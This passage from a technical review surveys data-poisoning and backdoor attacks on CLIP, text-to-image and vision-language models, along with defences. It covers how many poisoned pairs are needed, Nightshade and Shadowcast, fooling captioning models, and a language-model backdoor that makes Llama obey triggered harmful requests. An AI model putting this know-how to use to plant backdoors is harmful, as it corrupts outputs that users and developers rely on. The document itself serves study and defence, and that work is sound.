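Their targeted attacks also leave it unclear whether the count or the rate of poisoned pairs matters. Three pairs in three million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 pairs in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. If only the count mattered, 15 pairs should have done better than three, and if only the rate mattered, the two results should have been equal. With 32 models, part of the drop could be chance. The larger dataset, YFCC, also seems harder to poison for reasons unrelated to size. Yao and colleagues trained on a million pairs from each source and tried to bring boats into the first five results for triggered searches. With Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to do this in over 80% of searches. With YFCC, the word trigger needed 75 pairs and the sentence trigger 250. They think YFCC needed more because its captions are noisier.

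Yao and colleagues also tested the effect of dataset size in 2025, with the opposite design. They kept the poisoning rate fixed and varied the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with it. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off. This is evidence against the idea that success depends only on the poisoning rate, since it would then have stayed the same. Yao and colleagues take the result as support for Carlini and Terzis's view that the number of poisoned pairs matters instead. But because the poisoned and clean data grew together, the test can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned pairs would keep working as clean data is added, which is what an attacker on a web-scale dataset needs to know.

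The only result in the table from a dataset of that size is the simulated attack on LAION-400M by Carlini and colleagues, which used 1,000 copies of each target picture. They report no attack with fewer copies, so their results don't show whether 100 or ten would have been enough.

Four of the ten misclassification attacks on LAION-400M failed even with 1,000 copies. That is surprising if only the number of poisoned pairs matters, because Yao and colleagues succeeded with 23 of 24 pictures using 35 pairs in a million. The results fit somewhat better if the poisoned share of the dataset matters. 1,000 copies in LAION-400M is the same share as about seven pairs in Conceptual Captions, where three pairs worked 40% of the time, so a success rate of 60% is plausible. Ten pictures and one model are too few to settle this, and the captions and image encoder also differed. Still, the result gives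 reason to doubt that a handful of pairs would be enough regardless of the dataset's size.

Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor, at least up to the modest size of 30 million parameters. They never managed to backdoor a model with one million parameters. With five million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Laboratories usually train larger models on larger datasets, which dilutes the poison, but the larger models' greater ability to learn from a few examples may partly make up for this.

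### Evidence from language models

The largest test of this idea uses only text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that ratio. They repeated each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random starts for each, for a total of 72 models.

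The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contains up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers compared the *perplexity* of the model's output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 20 without weakening the backdoor. Quadrupling the clean data for a model of the same size also made little difference, which suggests the result doesn't depend entirely on larger models learning faster.

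Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

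These experiments make a near-constant number of poisoned examples more plausible for CLIP, particularly for backdoors. Ordinary data almost never contain a checkerboard patch or a nonsense phrase, so adding more ordinary data gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor. The argument is weaker for attacks without a trigger. In Yang and colleagues' attack on searches for sheep, correct pairs about the same subject seemed to weaken the poison, and a larger dataset would contain more of them.

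The number 250 itself doesn't carry over to image-text pairs. A language model learns from hundreds of tokens in a poisoned document, while CLIP learns one match each time a poisoned pair appears. CLIP's loss also compares every pair with the others in its batch, which has no direct equivalent in next-token prediction. Making a language model produce gibberish is an easy goal because any nonsense will do, whereas an attacker on CLIP has to move pictures toward one particular class. Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviour might require more poisoned data even in language models.

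In LAION-400M, Carlini and Terzis's backdoor would need 300 poisoned pairs under the first rule, which fixes the count, and about 41,000 under the second, which fixes the rate. By the earlier estimate, about 1,300 of the dataset's captions containing "banana" belong to images on expired domains. Someone who could buy all those domains would control over four times as many images as a banana backdoor needs under the first rule, but only about 3% of what it needs under the second.

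## What changes when the model generates text or images?

CLIP measures how well a picture and a sentence match, so an attacker who poisons it can only change which match scores highest. Generative models produce new text or pictures, which gives the attacker more outputs to manipulate. A *text-to-image model*, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a picture from a written prompt. A *vision-language model*, such as LLaVA, takes a picture and a question and writes an answer.

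Both kinds of model learn from pictures paired with text, but they use the text differently. Most text-to-image models train by *diffusion*. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. If the training data pair the word "cat" with the wrong pictures, the model generates the wrong thing when someone asks for a cat.

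In a vision-language model the text is the output. For an image $I$, a question $T$ and a stored answer with words $o_1,\dots,o_N$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(o_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1},I,T).$$

Training raises the probability of every word in a training example's answer, so an attacker can teach the model a whole misleading argument instead of just a wrong label.

### Changing what a word makes the model draw

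*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants the prompt "cat" to produce a statue. The simplest way is to add pictures of statues with captions about cats, which are mismatched pairs like those used against CLIP. Nightshade, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, gets the same result with pictures that look like cats and have correct captions.

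Nightshade can do this because Stable Diffusion doesn't learn directly from pixels. A separate encoder first compresses each picture into features, and the diffusion model learns to produce features of that kind. The attacker uses feature collision to give a picture of a cat nearly the same features as a picture of a statue, with changes too small for a person to notice. Training then goes wrong in three steps:

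1. A person sees a cat, so the caption "cat" looks right.
2. The encoder turns the picture into features that resemble those of a statue.
3. The diffusion model learns to produce such features when the prompt mentions a cat.

As with classifiers, the attacker has to know the encoder. Wu and colleagues expect poisons made for one model to have little effect on a model with different features. But while feature collision makes a classifier misclassify one chosen picture, Nightshade has no target picture and affects everyone who types the poisoned word in a prompt.

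The number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends on how many genuine images of the same concept are in the training set. The Nightshade paper found that most concepts are rare even in large collections such as LAION-Aesthetics, so an attacker has to outweigh only a small part of the data. 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images were enough to corrupt a concept such as "dog". The Nightshade attack needed fewer than 100 images against SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

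The damage also spreads to related words. Nightshade's designers observed this, and *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) reports it for attacks that make a harmless prompt, such as "a photo of a cat", produce unsafe pictures. That study identifies similarity between concepts as an important cause. The spread is a drawback for an attacker who wants to corrupt only one prompt, because more users will see strange results and someone may investigate.

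### Changing what the model writes about a picture

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea in the other direction, from pictures to text. In one test, the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker takes pictures of Biden, writes captions that name him, and alters the pictures so that their features resemble those of Trump pictures. Each colour value changes by at most 8 out of 255. The model learns to write "Joe Biden" in response to Trump-like features, and later does so for ordinary photographs of Trump.

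Xu and colleagues call this a *Label Attack*, because the false answer is a simple name. Their *Persuasion Attack* trains the model to give a false description instead. For example, the attacker alters pictures of healthy meals to give them the features of junk food, and pairs them with text explaining why the meals are nutritious. Every pair looks correct to a person, but the trained model describes junk food as healthy.

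A vision-language model first describes each picture, and GPT-3.5 then rewrites the description into a caption that stresses the attacker's message. Without the rewrite, a caption might list the food on the plate and never mention health, which would make the poison much weaker.

The main experiments fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 detailed image descriptions. With 30 poisoned pairs (under 1%), both Label Attacks succeeded on more than 60% of new pictures. With 50 pairs (1.4%), the model misidentified Trump over 95% of the time and mistook a "check engine" light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard tests of visual question answering barely changed.

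The Persuasion Attacks are harder to measure. GPT-3.5 classified whether each answer supported the attacker's message, and its labels matched those of human judges 99% of the time. But in one of the two tasks, the attacker wanted the model to describe playing video games as good for physical health, and a model trained on clean data already did this for about half the test pictures. The attack could therefore raise that rate by at most about 50 percentage points.

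The image encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning, as is common for vision-language models. Feature collision had worked best against classifiers under the same condition. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact encoder, since poisoned images made using two other vision-language models also worked against LLaVA-1.5, but less well.

*Shadowcast* is a clean-label attack, but the attacker must supply both the picture and the text. Xu and colleagues chose accurate captions because fine-tuning data are usually of higher quality than web data, and a person checking them would notice a mismatched pair. Someone who could only alter pictures already in the dataset would have to rely on its existing captions, which may not emphasize what the attacker needs.

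### Altering pictures in preference data

After fine-tuning, developers often train a model further on people's preferences. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), each example has a picture $I$, a question $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}\right]\right),$$

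where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage began, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer more strongly than it did at the start.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisons this stage with correct preferences. A typical example pairs a picture of Biden with a question about who he is, and marks "Biden" as a better answer than "Trump". With the original picture, this would teach the model to identify him correctly. The attacker changes the picture by at most 8 out of 255 per colour value, using the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues developed for classifiers. Training on the altered picture then pushes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training it to call Trump "Biden".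 The attacker makes many such examples and keeps those that push the parameters most strongly in that direction.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. The other two tasks are to make the model call red cars blue and red traffic lights green. A poisoning rate of 2% means two poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

| Method | Trump as Biden (2%) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red light as green (2%) |
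|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the pictures | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered pictures, preferences swapped | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The last row is equivalent to a false label, because it trains the model to prefer the wrong answer about real pictures of Trump, red cars and red lights. The altered pictures worked about as well without any false preference. But the attacker needed the exact starting parameters of the victim's model to make them, while swapping two answers only requires the ability to edit the data.

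Feature collision did surprisingly badly in Jian and Yang's study. A similar method in *Shadowcast*, the source of their Biden and Trump pictures, made over 95% of answers about Trump wrong at a poisoning rate of 1.4%. Jian and Yang suggest that preference training depends on finer differences in meaning than classification does. This isn't entirely convincing, because the answers in these tasks are essentially a name or a colour. The two studies also used different models and training data, so the training stage may not be the only reason for the different results.

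Jian and Yang describe their poisoning as image-only because they alter only the pictures. However, their attacker contributes complete examples, and so also chooses the question and both answers. An attacker who could change only images would have to find suitable questions and answers already in the dataset.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

An attacker can also change only the text and leave every picture unaltered. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary object, such as a surfboard, as the trigger. A small classifier scores how strongly the object appears in each training picture. If the score is above a threshold, the attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the caption, so a lower threshold poisons more captions. The trained model describes most pictures normally but adds the phrase when a picture contains a surfboard.

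Nobody has to put a patch on a picture to set off this backdoor, so users can trigger it by accident. But the attacker in this study has access to the training process as well as the data. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{poison}},$$

and the attacker can raise $\gamma$ to give a few poisoned examples more influence. Someone who only supplied captions couldn't do this. The experiments also trained only the small adapter that connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. Shen and colleagues report high success rates on three vision-language models, but an outsider who can only add data might do worse.

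Their second attack makes a model refer to cats as dogs without any training example that mentions cats. During training, the attacker suppresses the model's internal signals for features associated with cats. This leaves a backdoor in the finished model, but the attack isn't data poisoning, because the attacker tampers with the training process itself.

Shen and colleagues also say that all earlier backdoors in vision-language models, including *Shadowcast*, rely on triggers made of altered pixels. That is misleading for *Shadowcast*, which alters only training pictures. An ordinary photograph later produces the wrong answer, so the attack has no trigger in the usual sense.

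### When a model writes the captions

The attacks so far assume that the model trains on the captions stored with the pictures, but many developers now replace those captions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found information about the training data of ten. Of these, the eight released since DALL-E 3 in 2023 had all trained on captions written by a vision-language model, because the text people put beside web pictures is often poor. Six of the eight used a captioning model that anyone can download.

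Rewriting the captions corrects ordinary mismatched pairs. If an attacker uploads a statue with the caption "cat", the captioning model describes a statue and the false caption disappears. The attacker may have chosen both the picture and its caption, but only the picture reaches the training set. In practice, paired access becomes image-only access. (Nightshade still works, because its pictures look like cats to the captioning model too.)

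Wu and colleagues poison a text-to-image model by making a captioning model mislabel its training images. They change each colour value in a picture of a statue by at most 16 out of 255, so that the captioning model's encoder gives it the features of a particular cat picture. The captioning model then writes a detailed description of a cat, and the text-to-image model trains on the statue picture with that caption. The attacker can therefore put a false caption in the training set by changing only an image file.

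| | Nightshade | Shadowcast | Attack on the captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | A cat | Biden | A statue |
| Whose features the picture has | A statue | Trump | A cat |
| Text used in training | About a cat (true) | About Biden (true) | About a cat (false) |
| Result | Asked for a cat, the model draws a statue | Shown Trump, the model writes "Biden" | Asked for a cat, the model draws a statue |

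*The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which sorts attacks on text-to-image models by type, describes this indirect route as poisoning the captioning model. In Wu and colleagues' version, however, the captioning model is unchanged. It writes a wrong caption for an altered picture, and that caption poisons another model.

Wu and colleagues tested altered pictures from two collections on three public captioning models. They counted an attack as successful if the caption named the attacker's concept, left out the real one, and matched a picture of the attacker's concept better than a picture of the real one. The attack succeeded on 71% to 73% of the altered pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and on 89% to 93% of those from the other collection, which has more detailed photographs.

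The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, poisoning 25 concepts at once. The table shows how often the model failed to draw the requested concept.

| Poisoned pictures per concept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

Each concept needs only 125 pictures, but the 25 concepts together add up to 3,125, a quarter of the training set. The captioning model had already given every one of these pictures a false caption. At a success rate of 72%, an attacker would need to upload about 174 pictures to get 125 false captions. The failure rate also includes any drawing that a CLIP classifier doesn't recognize as the requested concept, whether it shows a statue or just a mess. Wu and colleagues say the drawings often showed what the attacker wanted, but they don't give a rate.

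One model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was also trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs. With 500 poisoned pictures per concept (12,500 in total, or 2.5% of the pairs), it failed 97% of the time.

The altered pictures worked better than ordinary mismatched pairs against Stable Diffusion 2.1, by 1 to 10 percentage points depending on the picture collection and the captioning model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the alterations make the model change more in each training step. If so, the effect is limited to some models, because the two kinds of poison worked almost equally well against SDXL (94% and 93%) and FLUX (99% and 100%), a newer model with a different design.

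Attacking an unknown captioning model is harder. Pictures made for one captioning model fooled another less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues got better results by making each picture work against eight public image encoders at once. These pictures fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service 42% of the time and Google's 45% of the time.

The paper's abstract gives a higher success rate for these services, over 73%, but that figure is for the next step, in which the researchers trained text-to-image models on pictures that had already received false captions (the models' failure rates were 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's). A real attacker could select pictures in the same way by submitting them to the captioning service first, but only if they knew which service the victim used. Microsoft charged \$0.60 per 1,000 captions and Google charged \$1.50.

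Machine-written captions could also help an attacker who buys expired domains. Carlini and colleagues could only use addresses whose published captions already named the right class. If the victim replaces every published caption, the attacker could use any of the roughly 204,000 pictures in LAION-400M whose domains could be bought for \$1,000 in total. The altered pictures would still have to fool the victim's captioning model, and neither study tested this combination.

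Some people who can alter only the images want to do so to protect themselves. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider a malicious user who collects someone's photographs from social media, adds captions with names and relationships, and fine-tunes a vision-language model to reveal them. The owner of the photographs can't control those captions but can alter the pictures before posting them. If $z$ is the embedding of a photograph, the method pushes the altered version's embedding in the opposite direction, toward $-z$. The model then learns to connect the person's name with features that ordinary photographs of that person don't have. Miao and colleagues report that this protection works on several models, even when the owner alters only some of the photographs.

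### Fine-tuning sets and web-scale data

Nearly all these results come from small datasets, and most come from fine-tuning a model already trained on a much larger dataset. The table compares them with the attack on LAION-400M, in which Carlini and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch.

| Study | Training | Dataset | Poisoned examples for one target | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% |
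| Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 12,500 | 125 | 1% |
| Wu and colleagues | From scratch | About 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% |
| Carlini and colleagues | From scratch | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% |

The largest dataset in the generative experiments is about 800 times smaller than LAION-400M. Fine-tuning also favours the attacker at any dataset size, because the model is trained on the poison last and a frozen encoder keeps the altered features in place. But fine-tuning data are often more carefully chosen, so getting 50 examples into a set of 3,500 may be harder than getting 1,000 into an unchecked web scrape.

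Attacks on text-to-image models may also work at web scale, at least for uncommon words, because most concepts are rare in the training data. A word that appears in one caption in 100,000 would have about 4,000 genuine pictures in LAION-400M. If an attacker needed one poisoned picture for each genuine one, they would need 4,000, or about 0.001% of the dataset. For a word in one caption in 1,000, they would need about 400,000, nearly twice what \$1,000 worth of expired domains could supply. The one-to-one ratio is an assumption, and none of the generative experiments tested how the required ratio changes as the dataset grows.

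## Which defences carry over from images to image-text pairs?

Several early defences for image classifiers look for odd groups of pictures within a class. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of dogs and labels them "bird". The trained network recognizes real birds by shape and colour, but it classifies these dogs as birds because of the trigger, so the pictures labelled "bird" form two groups with different features.

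*Activation clustering* splits the feature vectors of each class into two clusters and treats the class as suspicious if one cluster is small and clearly separate. The *spectral signatures* method looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. Let $r_i$ be the feature vector of the $i$-th picture in the class, $\bar r$ the average of these vectors, and $v$ the direction of greatest variation, with length 1. Each picture gets the score

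$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the defender removes the pictures with the highest scores. For example, suppose a class has 95 real birds at position 0 along $v$ and five triggered dogs at position 10. The average is 0.5, so each bird scores 0.25 and each dog 90.25.

Both methods need class labels. If the defender pooled the pictures from all classes, the direction of greatest variation might separate animals from vehicles, and the dog pictures containing the trigger would no longer stand out.

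### Without class labels

A captioned dataset has no fixed classes, and each caption usually belongs to just one picture, so a defender has no ready-made group to search for outliers. The defender could treat every pair whose caption mentions bananas as a class, but would have to do the same for every other word an attacker might choose.

Some defences from supervised learning don't use class labels. One of them, *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, flags the examples with the lowest training loss, because networks tend to learn a trigger quickly. *CleanCLIP* tested this method on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The method found about 65% of the pairs with a visible patch and 54% of those with a blended pattern, but the finished models were still almost completely vulnerable. It found three of the 1,500 pairs in the banana variant, which keeps the true captions.

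Huang and colleagues also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, along with *Cognitive Distillation*, which looks for the smallest part of a picture that keeps the model's output the same. If that part is a small patch, it may be a trigger. They measured detection by the *AUC*, the probability that a poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. For a patch with false captions, Anti-Backdoor Learning scored 28% and Cognitive Distillation 97%. For the same patch with true captions, Cognitive Distillation dropped to 49%.

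Huang and colleagues suggest that loss is a poor signal in CLIP because it depends on the other pairs in the batch. A correct pair can have a high loss just because the batch contains similar captions.

### Checking the picture against its caption

Defenders can check each picture against its caption to catch pairs that were already mismatched when the dataset was compiled. An integrity hash can't catch these pairs because it only detects changes made after the hash was recorded.

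Yang and colleagues use a CLIP model to calculate the cosine distance between the image and text in each pair. They suggest labelling a random sample of pairs by hand to choose a threshold, then removing every pair above it. On Flickr-PASCAL they used a threshold of 0.80, which removes pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.20. The false pairs, which matched sheep captions with aeroplane pictures, generally had larger distances than the correct pairs.

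In *TraceGuard*, a later preprint on a different filter, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind, based on CLIP similarity, against 19 attack configurations. The table gives exact figures for eight of them.

| Attack | Does the text fit the picture? | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture with false captions (Carlini and Terzis) | No | 100% | 4.8% |
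| Patch with false captions (Carlini and Terzis) | No | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| False pairs for image search (Yang and colleagues) | No | 99.7% | 4.7% |
| BadCLIP | No | 97.7% | 3.6% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | No | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | Partly | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| Phrase added to true captions (Shen and colleagues) | Mostly | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Shadowcast | Yes | 0% | 5.2% |

The filter removes nearly all the mismatched pairs but few or none of those that look consistent. Removing 5% of the data at random would have caught about 5% of the poisons, so against the last two attacks the filter was hardly better than chance, or worse. (The BadCLIP figure is uncertain, because a separate test in the same preprint found that similarity hardly distinguished BadCLIP's poisons from clean data.)

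*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) gives another example, in which the trigger is an ordinary word and the attacker's target is related to it in meaning. In a test on FashionIQ, a set of clothing pictures, the trigger was "tank" and the target was clothing resembling a tank top. The CLIP distances of clean and poisoned pairs largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

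More elaborate checks help only somewhat. *Versatile Data Cleanser* uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between picture and text. In Li and colleagues' tests, it removed 47% of the poisons on average, compared with 37% for the similarity filter. It also removed 23% of the clean examples, compared with 5% for the filter.

The filter also needs a trustworthy model, which someone training the first CLIP on a new dataset may not have. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tried using the model in training as its own filter after one pass through a million pairs. They even set the filter's threshold using knowledge of which pairs were poisoned. With 50 poisoned pairs for each target picture, removing 75% of the poison also removed 16% of the clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded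 more than half the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, removing 75% of the poison also removed 98% of the clean data.

### Changing how the model trains

The defence that Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman propose, *RoCLIP*, stops training on the stored pairs in some passes through the data. It keeps a changing pool of captions, equal to about 2% of the dataset. In every third pass, it ignores each picture's own caption and uses the closest one in the pool:

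$$n(i)=\arg\max_{j\in\text{pool}}\cos\big(f(x_i),g(t_j)\big),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. Training then pulls picture $x_i$ toward caption $t_{n(i)}$.

Suppose an attacker has paired a picture of a deer with captions about trucks. Early in training, the model has seen many correct pairs about deer and trucks, so it places the deer picture closer to captions about animals. In some passes through the data, RoCLIP therefore pulls the picture toward one of those animal captions, while still matching a correctly captioned picture of a truck with another truck caption. In the remaining passes, the model trains on the original pairs as usual, so RoCLIP has to undo the false association before it becomes strong. RoCLIP also crops, recolours and blurs the pictures and swaps or deletes words in the captions.

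Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained models on a million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions. They chose 16 target pictures and gave each 50 false captions. After ordinary training, the model misclassified 15 of the 16 as the attacker wanted (93.75%). With the defence RoCLIP, it misclassified two (12.5%). RoCLIP also reduced the success rate of a backdoor made from 150 patched pictures from 78% to 0%. In a test with 100,000 pairs, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor that used correctly captioned patched pictures from 97.3% to 0%.

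Much of this protection comes from altering the pictures and captions. With 100,000 pairs, this alone reduced the targeted attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5% and the backdoor's from 42.3% to 0.33%. The caption pool alone reduced them to 0% and 0.67%.

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% with CLIP to 6.6% with RoCLIP, a loss of nearly a third, although the paper describes the two models' zero-shot accuracy as similar. Linear-probe accuracy improved by up to about 12 percentage points. Against attacks that poisoned up to 1% of the data, the researchers had to use the pool in every second pass, which lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 21.3%.

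*SafeCLIP*, the defence in *Better Safe than Sorry*, classifies pairs as safe or risky and trains on each group differently. It first trains the image encoder to match altered versions of the same picture, and the text encoder to match altered versions of the same caption. It then trains briefly on the pairs with a low learning rate, so that the model learns common associations without fitting every false caption. SafeCLIP treats pairs whose picture and caption are highly similar at this point as safe, and continues to train the model to match them. It trains on the pictures and captions of the other pairs separately, so a false caption cannot affect how the model encodes its picture.

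The SafeCLIP paper reports that the defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 0%, and that of several backdoor attacks from as high as 100% to 0%, without lowering CLIP's performance. Other researchers got much worse results. When Huang and colleagues tested the part of SafeCLIP that identifies poisoned pairs, its AUC was 83% for images with a patch and a false caption, but 47% for images with a patch and a true caption. The second kind is harder to detect because the method relies on similarity between image and caption, and a true caption matches its image.

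Li and colleagues found that SafeCLIP reduced the success of Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack by only 12.5 percentage points, while accuracy on clean data fell by 77 points. Their training set had only 100,000 pairs, which may be too few for SafeCLIP's first stages to learn reliable associations. The results for the targeted attack and the patch also change mostly in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests that each was tested on about eight pictures. These results cast doubt on SafeCLIP's perfect scores, but give little idea of how well it would work on a larger dataset.

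### Repairing a poisoned model

Yang and colleagues also tried to repair a poisoned model by fine-tuning it on clean captioned images from Visual Genome with the usual CLIP loss. This undid their attack on searches for sheep.

The same approach fails against a backdoor. *CleanCLIP* fine-tuned poisoned models on 100,000 clean pairs with the ordinary loss, and the patch still worked 99.8% of the time. The results probably differ because clean data contain correct pairs about sheep, which contradict the false ones, but no pictures with the attacker's patch, so nothing in them corrects the model's response to it. Yang and colleagues also planted their attack by fine-tuning, which may leave a weaker association than training from scratch.

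The repair that *CleanCLIP* proposes adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}.$$

The first term matches pictures with captions as before. The second matches each picture and each caption with an altered copy of itself, while pushing other pictures and captions away. To lower the second term, the image encoder has to separate pictures by what they show. A backdoored encoder instead groups all patched pictures together, whatever they show.

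In a clean model, the embeddings of a picture and a copy of it with a trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 (calculated from the published distances). In a poisoned model, the similarity fell to 0.19, so the trigger had almost completely replaced the picture's own content in the embedding. After the repair, the similarity rose to about 0.72.

The table shows results for models trained from scratch on three million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The true-caption attack is the banana variant.

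| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning with CLIP loss | Fine-tuning with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 99.9% | 99.8% | 10.5% |
| Blended pattern, false captions | 99.5% | 99.0% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping, false captions | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| Patch, true captions | 83.6% | 70.1% | 11.1% |

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 18–19% with both losses. Using only the second loss reduced every attack's success rate to under 1%, but accuracy fell to 11–13% because training no longer aligned the encoders' outputs.

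The second loss helped much less when the researchers added it during training on the poisoned data. The patch with true captions stopped working, but the patch with false captions still worked 91% of the time. During repair, the model is no longer trained on the poisoned pairs, so they can't rebuild the association that the second loss breaks.

The amount and source of the clean data matter too. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch with false captions still worked 53% of the time. With 100,000 pairs from COCO and a stronger second loss, it worked 29% of the time. A simpler option for a user who only needs a classifier is to fine-tune the image encoder on labelled pictures. Doing this with 50,000 ImageNet pictures reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0.17% or less, but the result is an ordinary classifier with fixed classes.

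*CleanCLIP* also tested OpenAI's published model. The researchers planted a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, then repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and the model's accuracy ended at 57%, compared with 59.6% for the original model. As with BadCLIP, the poison entered only during fine-tuning, so a backdoor learned over a full training run might be harder to remove.

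### Searching for isolated embeddings

Huang and colleagues' detector looks for poisoned pictures that are far from clean ones. It first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, so that any backdoor forms, and then computes the embeddings of the pictures in random batches. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, one version of the score is

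$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A picture scores 2 if its 16th-nearest neighbour is at distance 0.9 and each of its neighbours has its own 16th-nearest neighbour at 0.45.

In the whole dataset, the poisoned pictures form a tight cluster, so they have many close neighbours, but a random batch usually separates them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned picture in a batch of 1,024 has a $0.9999^{1023}\approx 90\%$ chance of being the only one. Its nearest neighbours are then distant clean pictures. A low poisoning rate therefore helps this detector, although it makes the attack harder to find by inspecting samples.

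They tested it on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download. With a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, the score above had an AUC of 99.9% for the patch with false captions, 97.1% for the patch with true captions and almost 100% for a targeted attack. With a ViT-B/16 instead, the AUC for the patch with true captions was only 71%. That backdoor worked only 19% of the time, so the model may not have learned it well enough for the score to distinguish poisoned pictures from clean ones. A defender can use a ResNet-50 for detection and train a different model on the cleaned data.

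Removing the most suspicious 10% of the pairs and retraining brought the success rate of most attacks below 1%, with little change in accuracy. For the patch attack, removing 1% was enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that means discarding about 23,000 pairs to remove 230 poisoned ones. Cleaning the dataset reportedly takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but this excludes training the first model, which takes roughly 100 GPU hours.

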